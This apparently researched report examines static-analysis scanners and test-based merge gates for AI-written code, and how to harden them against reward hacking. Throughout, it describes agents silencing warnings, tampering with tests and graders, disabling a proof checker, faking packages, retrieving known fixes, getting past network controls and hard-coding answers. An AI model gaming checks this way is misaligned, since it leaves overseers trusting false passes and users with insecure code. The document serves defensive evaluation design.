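Starting with the most severe warnings helps only if the severity labels are right. *An Empirical Study on Bug Severity Estimation using Source Code Metrics* (2022) found that SpotBugs, a popular Java scanner, labelled two critical bugs and 20 high-severity ones as low severity in one collection of real bugs. A gate that blocks code only for severe warnings would have let all 22 bugs through.

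Estimates of the share of warnings that are false vary widely. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites research in which developers wanted fewer than 15% to 20% of warnings to be false, whereas more than 76% can be irrelevant to any real vulnerability. Sonar, which makes the SonarQube scanner, puts its own false positive rate at 3.2%, based on user feedback on 137 million issues in 2025. That figure covers only the warnings that users chose to rate.

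*Sifting the Noise* (2026) measured the share of safe code that scanners flag. On its benchmark, Semgrep, a widely used pattern-based scanner, caught 90.4% of the vulnerable examples but also flagged 74.8% of the safe ones. At least one of four scanners flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 safe examples (98.3%). Language-model agents that reviewed the warnings cut this share to 6.3%. Such filtering could make scanners much more useful, though it can also remove warnings about real vulnerabilities.

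### How many real faults scanners find

*How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (Habib and Pradel, 2018) tested three Java scanners on 594 real bugs from 15 popular projects. The bugs came from an extended version of the collection that Just and colleagues had used to study mutants. An earlier study reported detection rates of 50% to 95%, but it counted a bug as found if a scanner gave any warning on a faulty line. One of its scanners flagged up to 57% of all lines, so many of those detections were coincidental.

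Habib and Pradel were stricter. They kept a warning only if it was on a line that the developers' fix had changed, or if it disappeared after the fix. This reduced 5,247 warnings to 153 candidates, which they checked by hand. In one case, the faulty method multiplied numbers incorrectly, but the scanner's warning on that line was about a missing label, so they didn't count it. In another, a function ignored the time zone that the caller had given it, and they counted the warning because it described that bug.

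The three scanners together found 27 of the 594 bugs, or 4.5%. Only four of the 27 were found by more than one scanner, so running several tools helps, but not by much. Habib and Pradel examined 20 of the missed bugs and found that 14 were specific to the application, such as a special case the programmer had forgotten, and matched no general pattern. The absolute-value version of `smaller` is a bug of this kind.

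Small bugs are not much easier to catch. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) looked at Java bugs confined to one statement and counted a bug as found if SpotBugs gave any warning on the right line. SpotBugs still found only about 12% of them, and with every type of warning switched on, it reported more than 200 million possible bugs.

These bugs are a hard sample for any tool because developers had already committed them. But automatically generated test suites did better on similar bugs in the study by Just and colleagues, exposing them about 20% of the time under somewhat favourable conditions.

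Scanners do better on security faults, which follow more regular patterns. Lipp and colleagues ran six C scanners on 27 programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. The best, a commercial tool, missed 47% of the vulnerabilities when any warning in an affected function counted as a detection, and 80% when it had to flag every affected function and name the right class of weakness. The best combinations of scanners missed between 30% and 69%, but the share of functions they flagged was 15 percentage points higher.

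More sophisticated analysis didn't always help. Flawfinder, which only matches patterns, found roughly as many vulnerabilities as CodeQL on the looser definitions and flagged fewer functions. (CodeQL had a handicap. It produced no results for one group of programs after two weeks of running, so it scored zero on 59 of the 192 vulnerabilities.)

Lipp and colleagues also suggest that scanners look better on artificial tests because planted security bugs are usually a small change to one instruction. The scanner Infer had found 79% of the vulnerabilities in one such test set. In *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026) reviewed 246 security scanners. They found that most target a narrow set of weaknesses, and that attackers could rarely exploit what the tools detect. They also criticised most evaluations for using custom benchmarks too small for a robust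 assessment.

Scanners did worst in the newest large comparison. For *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) collected 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 fixed versions of C and C++ code from 1,116 projects. They recorded whether each scanner gave a warning in the files that the security fix had changed.

| Scanner | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
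| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 release | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2021 release | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

CodeQL's newest release flags nearly three times as many vulnerable code versions as the 2021 release, but also nearly three times as many fixed ones. Only the 2024 release of Infer distinguished the two groups at all.

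This method probably penalises scanners for some correct warnings, because a fixed version may contain other real faults. It also credits them for any warning on a vulnerable version, even one unrelated to the vulnerability. In HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, CodeQL flagged a possible overflow both before and after a security fix. The fix made the program reject an empty header and left the flagged line unchanged. The comparison is still fair for a gate that only checks whether there are warnings, and it suggests that this check gives almost no information about whether a known vulnerability is still there.

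Scanners can do much better when they are tailored to one code base. Facebook built a scanner called Zoncolan for its own server code, and by 2019 it was detecting 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs, more than human security reviews or outside researchers. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023) describes a study by Mehrpour and LaToza, who rewrote problems from human code reviews as scanner rules and estimated that such rules might detect up to three-quarters of defects. That estimate is an upper limit that assumes somebody writes all the rules, and current tools detect far fewer defects.

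Language models may overtake scanners at finding vulnerabilities. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran the free version of Semgrep on four WordPress plugins with known vulnerabilities. Semgrep reported 19 issues but none of the known vulnerabilities, while a language model found three of the four. The sample is tiny, and better Semgrep rules might have changed the result.

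Scanners mostly catch faults that tests miss. *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (2017), based on several mainly industrial projects, found that the two methods detected completely different defects. A rough estimate can therefore treat their misses as independent and multiply the miss rates. If tests miss 20% of faulty changes and a scanner misses 95% of those, 19% still get through. For C vulnerabilities, with the best scanner and the loosest definition of detection, the share getting through falls from 20% to about 9%. Both estimates assume that somebody fixes every fault the scanner flags.

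### Clean scans of AI-written code

Scanners are attractive for AI-written code because there is so much of it to check. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) tested two scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, on Python programs written by three open models. They judged the programs' security separately from the scanners, using security tests, live attacks or an AI judge, depending on the benchmark.

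On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 programming tasks, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test, depending on the model. The two scanners flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of these insecure programs. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models, 62.0% of all working programs were insecure, compared with a calculated 61.5% of those that both scanners passed.

A second benchmark, RiskyPy, contains only tasks on which scanners are likely to raise warnings. Scanners flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure programs there, but they also flagged most of the secure ones. A clean scan was still some evidence of security. About 46% of DeepSeek's working programs were insecure, compared with roughly 27% of those that scanned clean. But only one in ten of its working programs scanned clean, so the 27% figure is based on 22 programs.

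Security is also hard to judge on RiskyPy. Two experienced engineers who labelled the same 50 programs as secure or insecure agreed on only 33 of them. The AI judge agreed with each engineer slightly more often than the two engineers agreed with each other.

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) tested whether code that passes scanners can still be exploited. They took 1,355 Python samples from three security datasets and kept the 654 that produced no warnings from Bandit or Semgrep. A language model looked for weaknesses in these files, and an agent then tried to exploit each one by running the code in an isolated environment. The agent succeeded in at least three of five attempts on 83 of the 654 files (12.7%).

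That rate can't be applied to ordinary code, because many of the samples were deliberately insecure and a single dataset of adversarial code supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses. The same model proposed and confirmed the weaknesses, so it may have repeated its own mistakes. But the study may also have missed some faults, because nobody attacked the 419 clean files in which the model had proposed no weaknesses.

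The types of weakness are more informative than the rate. One common type was using predictable random numbers where an attacker must not be able to guess them. The agent confirmed 15 cases under one of the standard categories for this weakness, but neither scanner had reported anything in that category for any of the 1,355 files. A clean scan therefore means that the scanner recognised none of the patterns in its rules. It provides no evidence about weaknesses that the rules leave out, and very little about whether the code does what the team asked.

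A scanner can only catch flaws in code it has read. In the study by Tang and colleagues, every Semgrep run reported success, but 79% had logged a timeout or a failure to parse some of the code. In 109 cases Semgrep had scanned no files. Infer also reported thousands of scans as successful when its attempt to capture the program had failed or captured nothing. A gate that checks only for warnings will accept these scans, which have the same flaw as a test run that passes because it found no tests.

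### Why developers ignore warnings

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to get Google's engineers to use FindBugs, the predecessor of SpotBugs. In 2006, a team set up a web page listing the results of a nightly scan. FindBugs had found hundreds of real bugs, but hardly anybody visited the page.

The team then asked hundreds of engineers to spend a week in May 2009 reviewing the warnings. They reviewed 3,954, filed bug reports for 1,746, and fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Many of the warnings were correct, but the bugs weren't important enough to fix. In its third attempt, the team showed warnings during code review, but engineers lost confidence in them because too many seemed false. Google dropped this approach in 2011.

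Sadowski and colleagues list the reasons developers give for not using scanners, drawing on earlier work including a 2013 interview study by Brittany Johnson and others. Some warnings are false, and others describe problems that are possible in theory but never happen. A fix may be too risky or expensive. The tool may be slow or separate from developers' normal workflow, and its messages may be hard to understand or act on.

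A confusing message can make a correct warning useless. One Google check flagged calls that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, somebody reported a false alarm, but the check was right every time. The function accepted only one type of placeholder, and the users had tried others. The complaints stopped when the team added that fact to the message. Coverity's builders had the same problem with customers. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, a blog post on their article, dimvar (2019) notes that developers who don't understand an error will call it a false alarm, so Coverity avoids very sophisticated analyses whose results are hard to explain.

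Google therefore counts an "effective false positive" whenever a developer sees a warning and takes no action, even if the warning is correct. Warnings in code review come with a button marked "Not useful". If such clicks exceed 10% for a checking tool, the team disables it until its author improves it. The threshold was chosen somewhat arbitrarily but turned out to suit developers. Amazon similarly judges its rules by how often a warning leads to a change in the same review. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives* explains that a rule developers often ignore either gives many false alarms or offers advice that is hard to act on.

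The timing of a warning matters as much as its accuracy. Facebook at first ran Infer overnight on the code of its Android app, picked out 20 to 30 problems by hand, and sent them to the developers best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% were false alarms. Facebook then had Infer comment on new changes during code review, and developers fixed more than 70% of the problems it reported. The developers explained that a warning about old code interrupts their current work and may concern code they never worked on. During review, they are already thinking about the code.

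Warnings about old code may also matter less. When Google surveyed its developers, they considered 74% of the problems flagged during compilation to be real, but only 21% of those found in code that had already been merged. Testing and review have usually caught the worst problems before code is merged.

Some of the reasons developers ignore warnings should matter less to an agent. It can read all 1,000 warnings, and it gets them while it is still working on the change, as Facebook's developers did during review. But it is usually told to clear the warnings, and it may do so without checking whether each one is correct.

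### Blocking the merge

Google's compiler team noticed that developers ignored warnings but had to fix errors, because an error stops the program from building. So the team turned some checks into errors, but only if the problem they flagged was easy to understand, simple to fix and a matter of correctness rather than style, and only if they never stopped correct code from building. Before switching a check on, engineers fixed every existing instance of the problem in the company's code. By January 2018, engineers had contributed 733 checks to Error Prone, the tool that extends Google's Java compiler, though not all of them qualified as errors.

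Blocking works here because obeying the check is almost always right, but a rule that never gives a false alarm can cover only simple mistakes. Google showed the results of its other checks during code review, where a person could overrule them. A broader security scanner that blocks every merge it flags has no reviewer to overrule it, and 20%, 50% or 90% of what it blocks may be fine. Developers then need a way to bypass the scanner, which will work just as well when the fault is real.

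There are several ways to clear a warning without fixing the code. Most scanners skip a line marked with a special comment. A project's settings can switch off a rule or exclude a folder. Many gates also have a baseline, a list of old warnings that the team has accepted, and any warning added to it stops counting. Somebody can also rewrite the code so that the fault remains but no longer matches the rule.

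All of these except the last have legitimate uses. A suppression comment is the right response to a false alarm. A baseline lets a team start using a scanner on an old project without first dealing with thousands of warnings. Facebook similarly has Infer report only the problems that a change introduces. A gate that banned suppression altogether would force people to alter working code.

Developers seem to suppress warnings selectively. *Quieting the Static* (2023), a study of Java projects, found that developers could suppress almost any warning, but a typical project suppressed only a small portion of the bug patterns. Settings files usually silenced a larger group of warnings than comments in the code did.

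Suppressing one warning can hide others. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that first decides whether a SonarQube warning is correct, then either repairs the code or suppresses the warning. The agent is prompted to prefer a single-line comment to an instruction covering a whole class, because the wider one could hide warnings about code not yet written. A single-line comment still hides every warning on that line.

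Comments, settings and baselines leave traces that a reviewer can look for, but a rewrite that hides a weakness looks like any other repair, and the scanner reports it as one. An agent can also produce such a rewrite by accident, because scanners have faults. *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing* (2026) presents a tool that finds these faults by rewriting a program in ways that should have a predictable effect on the scanner's report, then comparing the reports. If two versions with the same weakness get different reports, an agent that keeps revising its code may reach the version that passes without understanding the warning.

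Researchers often use scanners as a source of reward when training models to write secure code. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) warns that a scanner can reward superficial rewrites that remove the warning but leave the weakness.

### Whether agents fix the fault or silence the warning

There is very little evidence on what agents do with scanner warnings in real projects. A useful study would count how many warnings they repair, suppress or disguise, and how many of the suppressed warnings were correct. The closest data come from the experiments by Lunghi and colleagues, but the models in those experiments wrote short programs from scratch and had no project settings or baseline to change.

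In one of their methods, software ran Semgrep after every line that the model wrote. If Semgrep raised a warning, the software deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the warning and some advice to the prompt, and let the model continue. These are the results on RiskyPy, as shares of all tasks:

| Model | Feedback | Works and has no warnings | Works and is secure | Works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
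| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | none | 10.0% | 52.5% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | warnings | 57.1% | 64.4% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | none | 19.2% | 34.7% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | warnings | 44.3% | 30.6% | 62.6% |

By the separate measure of security, feedback helped DeepSeek moderately and didn't help Qwen, though it appeared to work very well for both models when judged by the scanner alone. Both models also broke many programs that would otherwise have worked.

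Other ways of using the scanner gave the same result. Lunghi and colleagues compared four methods on each of the three models. All 12 combinations significantly increased the share of working programs with no warnings, but only two, both with DeepSeek, significantly increased the share that were working and secure. The better of those two made 66.2% of programs working and secure, compared with 63.5% when DeepSeek was asked to criticise and revise its own code without a scanner.

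Lunghi and colleagues have a category called "Silenced" for working programs in which the warning has gone but the code is still insecure. They caution that this doesn't necessarily mean the model hid anything. The model may have repaired the weakness that caused the warning and left another that the scanner never flagged. Many of the original warnings were also false, so removing them couldn't make the code any safer. Whether or not the model hid anything, a clean report from a scanner is weaker evidence of security once the model has revised its code in response to that scanner.

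Feedback worked best for faults that a simple, local change could fix. Feedback from one Semgrep rule, which recommends replacing an unsafe XML parser with a safer one, did more good than harm for two of the three models. The Qwen models often broke the program when a fix required restructuring the code. Stronger models would presumably manage more of those fixes, but the experiments didn't include any leading models.

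A stronger model won't necessarily disregard a warning when it should. Each task in a third benchmark, BaxBench, required a web server that accepted connections from other machines, but Semgrep has a rule against that. The prompt told the models to follow a warning's advice only if it didn't conflict with the task. They followed it anyway in 79 of 83 cases, which made the server unreachable. Sonar also warns that an agent forced to fix a problem that doesn't exist may introduce a real bug.

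One precaution is to limit what the model can change and have a person check the result. *WhatsCode* (2025) describes a system at WhatsApp that tries to fix existing lint warnings. The model receives the warning's description and a snippet of code covering 10 to 20 lines on either side of the problem. It can rewrite the snippet and request a few predefined actions, such as adding an import. A person reviews each successful fix before it goes into the code base. A reviewer who knows the application could notice, for example, that a fix stops a server from accepting connections.

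On BaxBench, the share of DeepSeek's applications that the researchers managed to attack fell from 32.1% to 22.2% with scanner feedback. The code looked more secure partly because some servers accepted no connections, so attacks couldn't reach them. The share of applications that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, which only ordinary functional tests revealed.

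## Locking the tests and sealing the environment

A functional test can expose a failure like that only if the agent hasn't altered the test or its result. In many projects, an agent can edit the tests, the scanner's settings and the software that runs them, and it can search the project's history and the internet for an existing solution. A team can block each of these routes. Most measurements of these protections come from benchmarks, where an agent rarely has a good reason to change the official tests, so they are weak evidence of the drawbacks the protections would have in a working project.

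### Read-only tests and settings

The simplest protection is to let the agent read the tests and scanner settings but not edit them. The agent then can't delete a failing test or switch off a scanner rule, though it can still cheat to pass a test without editing it, as GPT-5 did in ImpossibleBench.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined 419 exploit attempts from agent runs on three benchmarks and worked out which ones each protection would have made impossible by itself. Making files read-only would have prevented the tampering on about a third of the tasks where agents had altered something the grader relied on. On the rest, agents had changed other software that the tests used, or had put the change in the work they were supposed to hand in.

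On a task in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, one agent submitted a proof file with a setting that turned off a central part of the proof checker, so the grader accepted an invalid proof. Scanners have the same weakness, because an agent can include suppression comments in the code it submits. Locking the settings file doesn't affect these comments, so the gate also has to reject new ones or send them to a person.

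A lock blocks legitimate changes too. Suppose the team decides that `smaller` should now return the number closer to zero. The old test expects −7 for −7 and 3, so correct new code fails it, and the agent can't update the test. The agent also can't suppress a false alarm from the scanner. A lock can cover only the existing tests and let the agent add new ones, but that doesn't help when an old test is out of date.

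### A fresh copy of the tests

A gate can discard an agent's edits to the tests instead of preventing them. When the agent finishes, the gate restores the official test files and runs them on the agent's code.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tried this on machine-learning tasks in which agents had to improve a model's score and could edit the script that calculated it. The agents tried to change the script in about half of the runs, without being told to cheat. When the researchers calculated the score with an untouched copy of the script, none of these edits affected it. Using the copy increased the median running time by 25% to 31%, though the full set of protections added only about 2% when the agent made no edits. The copy didn't stop scripted attacks that read the test data during training, so the researchers had to block those separately. They used small open models,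 so the attempt rate is weak evidence about current agents.

The gate also has to restore the right files. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a repaired version of the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. The original grader restored test code but left sample data alone. On one task, every correct solution had to update a sample settings file that the official tests also changed. The two edits clashed, so the grader couldn't install its tests and marked the solution as failed. Clashes of this kind caused a total of 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to fail. The new grader restores every file that the official tests change, which fixed the problem.

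In a merge gate, using a fresh copy of the tests has much the same drawback as locking them. It reverts all of the agent's changes to existing tests, good or bad, so the new version of `smaller` fails the old test even if the agent correctly updated that test.

### A judge in a separate environment

Restoring the tests doesn't help if the agent has altered the software that runs them. Dan and colleagues found that a scripted agent could get full marks from the original SWE-Bench Pro grader by replacing a program the tests depended on, without editing any source code. Their new version copies the agent's changes into a clean environment and runs the tests there, without the replaced program.

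A separate environment was the most effective of the six protections that Zheng and colleagues compared. For four of the seven kinds of weakness they track, including leaked test information and altered test files, it would have closed the known routes on 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. That estimate is based on past exploits, and agents might have found other routes.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested separation against live attackers. They asked agents to get full marks on 102 command-line tasks without solving them. They then moved the judge to its own environment and had a weaker model repeatedly attack and repair it. Each repair had to keep accepting known good solutions, and a new honest attempt had to pass as well. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as shares of attempts:

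| Judge | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks that worked | Attacks that worked when the agent could read the judge's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Separate and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Protection barely hindered honest agents. But separation alone did little to stop an attacker that could read the judge's code, and agents on a company's project can normally read its tests. The attack rates are high partly because the researchers asked the agents to cheat, so the rates measure how well the judge resists attack rather than how often agents would attack it without being asked.

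Even in a clean environment, the agent's code has to run for the tests to check it, and once running, it can interfere with the tests and report a false pass. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SplitBench, which runs the code in one place and judges the results in another. For `smaller`, the judge would send the inputs −7 and 3 to the test environment, which would run the function and send back its answer. The judge would then compare that answer with the expected one, −7, which is never sent to the test environment. Code that took over the whole test environment could send back any number, but it would pass only if it sent −7.

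Coding agents converted 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks to this design, at a median cost of about $10 each. Houlamy and colleagues compared SplitBench with the original graders on 1,374 honest attempts, and the verdicts matched in 98.7%. In 12 of the 18 mismatches, the agent had changed the test files to suit its own code or added tests that didn't compile. SplitBench ignored those files, while the original graders used them. The researchers also ran 429 attempts to tamper with the grading. The original graders accepted 230, and SplitBench accepted none.

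SplitBench's design doesn't suit every task. It can't check, for example, whether code meets a speed target or whether a service the agent left running works properly. It also requires someone to separate each test's inputs from its expected answers. In most of the tasks converted from one benchmark, the researchers didn't do this for the regression tests, which check that existing features still work and sometimes number in the thousands. For those tests, SplitBench relies on the test runner's own report, which an agent could forge. A company with a large, old test suite would face the same problem.

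### Project history and the internet

Sealing the tests doesn't stop an agent from looking up an existing fix. Preventing that requires removing later versions from the project's history and restricting network access, because the agent could find the fix in either place.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer, measured the effect of closing both. Jain reports the company's study of SWE-Bench Pro in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 without being told which had passed. It concluded that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs. In 57% of all runs, the model had found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it had taken it from the project's history.

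Cursor then replaced the history with a single starting version and blocked network access except to sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

The drop is much smaller than the retrieval rate suggests. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes used a retrieved fix, it retrieved fixes for about 55% of all tasks, but sealing the environment lowered its score by 14 points. It could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer, although it may have remembered some fixes from training. The restrictions also blocked honest uses of the web, such as reading documentation, so losing access to the fixes may not explain the whole drop.

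Dan and colleagues got a similar result on the same benchmark. One leading model had copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them, or about two-thirds. Opus 5, a newer model, seems much less likely to look up solutions. With the network open, it contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of its runs on the repaired benchmark.

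Their network rule is stricter than Cursor's because agents can reach only the model that powers them. Unexpectedly, some agents that couldn't download a package they needed made a fake one. The fakes passed in the agents' own environments but failed in the clean one, because they weren't part of the submitted changes. Without this separate check, blocking the network would have stopped one kind of cheating but allowed another.

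Looser rules are also risky, because blocking a site is easier than controlling what an agent does on a permitted one. In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, agents got past network controls through vulnerabilities in a package server they were allowed to use. Houlamy and colleagues add that agents had earlier used the same server to pass notes between runs.

The value of a network block depends on whether the answer is online. Zheng and colleagues estimated that a block would have removed only 2% of the exposure in their collection, because most exploits took place inside the agent's own environment. In everyday work there is usually no later fix for the agent to find, and project history can explain why somebody wrote a strange line of code. Jain accepts that removing history or internet access would be wrong when evaluating how well agents use a real project's surroundings. Removing history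 and blocking the network make more sense for benchmarks and training than for a merge gate.

### Separate approval for changes to tests

Projects need a way to change their tests. A team can let the agent propose changes to the tests and settings but require somebody else to approve them. GitHub, for example, lets a team assign owners to particular files and require an owner's approval before a change to those files can merge. This prevents an agent from quietly weakening a test but permits legitimate updates that a lock or a fresh copy would block.

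The cost is the reviewer's time, but the gate can reduce it by running the old tests on the new code before anyone looks at the edits. If the old tests all pass, the agent's edits to them haven't hidden a failure. The reviewer needs to look closely only at old tests that now fail and that the agent has changed or deleted. (The team would still have to protect those tests in the merged version, or a weakened test could let through a fault in some later change.)

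If agents made 10,000 changes a year, 5% of them failed the old version of a test the agent had edited, and each of those took ten minutes to judge, approval would take about 83 hours a year. The reviewer has to compare the edit with the original request, because an agent can give a plausible reason for a bad edit. For `smaller`, changing the expected answer from −7 to 3 is correct only if the team has asked for the number closer to zero, and the test files alone don't show whether it has.

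*sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives its grader the agent's changes alongside the test and linter output, so a rewritten test suite is visible. The system also records signs of tampering, such as altered system software. A merge gate could use such records to flag changes for a closer look instead of blocking every unusual one.

### Several protections at once

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, released in May 2026, measured the effect of adding several protections together. It gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each job had an honest solution, but the environment also contained shortcuts like those in ordinary benchmarks. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

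The benchmark then tested four protections, separately and together:

| Protection | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised file names or codes that carry through the work | 5.2% |
| A check on each step of the work | 4.4% |
| No access to files the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the agent's environment, with strict input rules and protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

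The protections made no meaningful difference to how many tasks agents completed, which was 83.2% without them and 82.8% with all four. They seem to block largely different exploits. If each one cut the exploit rate by the same proportion whether or not the others were present, the rate with all four would be 1.3%, and the measured rate was lower than that.

All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the benchmark used fixed rules to identify exploits from logs, so it could miss new kinds of exploit. Exploits also became more common on harder versions of the tasks, rising from 0% to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to the paper, the benefit of such protections is likely to shrink unless designers keep improving them as models get better.

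In May 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that BenchJack, their automated auditor, had found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. They sort the flaws into eight types:

- the agent and the judge share an environment
- the agent can reach the answers
- the judge runs code or input that the agent controls
- an AI judge follows instructions hidden in the agent's work
- the scorer matches text too loosely
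- the scoring logic has gaps
- the judge trusts output that the agent could have altered
- the agent has more permissions than it needs

On four of the benchmarks, which already had fairly good isolation, three rounds of attack and repair cut the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on two of the four. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a single round of repairs stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack soon found others that worked on most tasks. The figures depend on BenchJack's skill, so a stronger agent may still be able to exploit tasks that BenchJack no longer can.

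### What a sealed gate still accepts

None of the six protections that Zheng and colleagues compared helped with weak acceptance criteria or with graders that treated their own failures as passes.

Houlamy and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to pass each of the 180 converted tasks without solving it, once with a general description of SplitBench and once with the judge's code but not the expected answers. It completed 307 attempts, and 64 passed. None of the 64 exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself, although the researchers had told the agent not to try to break out of its container. In 47 of them, the agent passed because the tests were too weak. These 47 attempts show that the tests for at least 34 of the 180 tasks (19%) accept unsolved work.

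One task asked for the number of tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) in a dataset. The test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the answer file, so the agent could pass without altering the test or finding out the answer. It submitted a file containing every number below ten million.

Likewise, a test suite without negative numbers would still accept the absolute-value version of `smaller`, however well the suite was protected. In the earlier example, making exploits impossible would reduce the number of faulty changes that got through only from about 4.8 in 20 to about four.

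## Hidden tests, stronger tests, AI reviewers and proofs

To stop that version of `smaller`, a team has to improve the checks themselves. It can run tests that the agent never sees, generate test inputs automatically, have an AI model review the code, or require a proof. All of these make it harder for wrong code to pass, but they catch different faults, and some need information that the team may not have.

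### What 300 hidden tests can show

Suppose a team picks 300 calls to `smaller` at random from real use, works out the right answers, and runs these held-out tests once on the finished code. If the code were wrong on 1% of real calls, its chance of passing all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if all 300 pass, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* passes and no failures is roughly 3/*n*.

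With a failure rate just below 1%, a function that runs a million times a day could still return almost 10,000 wrong answers daily. The sample can also miss rare inputs. If one real call in 500 involves a negative number, there is a 55% chance that none of the 300 tests does, in which case the absolute-value version would pass.

The rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, but developers usually pick tests by hand. It also assumes that nobody fitted the code to the tests. A program that stores the answers to all 300 tests will pass them and may be wrong on every other input, so the calculation gives no limit.

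### How a hidden suite wears out

An agent can learn about hidden tests from their results. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine learning competitions, where competitors submit lists of answers and see a score based on hidden correct ones. If the answers are all yes or no, a competitor can change one answer, resubmit, and tell which answer was right by whether the score rises or falls. With exact scores, a competitor can find 1,000 hidden answers in about 1,000 submissions without learning anything about the underlying problem.

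Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. If the margin is larger than the effect of one answer, a competitor who changes answers one at a time sees the same score every time.

If *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of hidden examples, the error in the published score can grow in proportion to √*k* with ordinary scoring, but no faster than (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3) with the Ladder. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √*k* by ten and the Ladder's limit by only about 1.26.

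In a simulated attack, ordinary scores quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's scores had only a small bias. But on real submissions from a competition on the website Kaggle, Blum and Hardt found little overfitting even with ordinary scoring. Hidden tests may therefore stay fairly reliable over repeated use when nobody is trying to extract the answers from them.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a stronger attack that can badly overfit the Ladder when the hidden set is small, and proposes releasing a randomised estimate of the score instead. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, proved a better error limit for a randomised Ladder. Halving the worst-case error takes about 5.7 times as many hidden examples under the new limit, compared with eight times as many under the old one.

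A merge gate can reveal even less if it reports only whether the code passed. Nine rejections then give an agent little help in fitting its tenth version to particular tests. If every version is wrong on at least 1% of real calls, the chance that any of *k* attempts passes all *n* tests is at most *k* × 0.99ⁿ. Keeping that limit below 5% takes about 300 tests for one attempt, 600 for 20 attempts, and 1,000 for 1,000 attempts.

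This works only if the gate stops at the first pass and never shows which tests failed. In training, or on a project that reuses one suite for years, the gate keeps giving verdicts after each pass. The number of possible verdict sequences can then double with every submission, and the number of tests needed can grow in proportion to the number of verdicts. Eventually the team has to replace the tests. Hiding which tests failed also makes honest debugging harder, so it makes sense to give the agent a visible suite to work with and keep the hidden one for the final decision.

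### Held-out tests against an AI judge

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, compared held-out tests with an AI judge as ways to detect cheating. They gave three coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, each in a folder that held the tests and the script that ran them, and let the agents edit everything in it. The researchers secretly held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, to run afterwards. They also checked for changes to the test files and had a language model read the problem and the finished code, but not the tests. People reviewed the cases that any method flagged.

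Nine of the problems had faulty tests, such as tests that accepted only one of many valid answers. Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers on 44% of these, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 on 33%, and Google's Gemini CLI on 22%. On the other 145 problems, the rates were 0.7%, 2.1% and zero respectively. But Claude Code also submitted what the researchers call heuristic solutions on 20.7% of those 145. One worked out the answer for small inputs and printed 0 for all large ones, because 0 was usually right.

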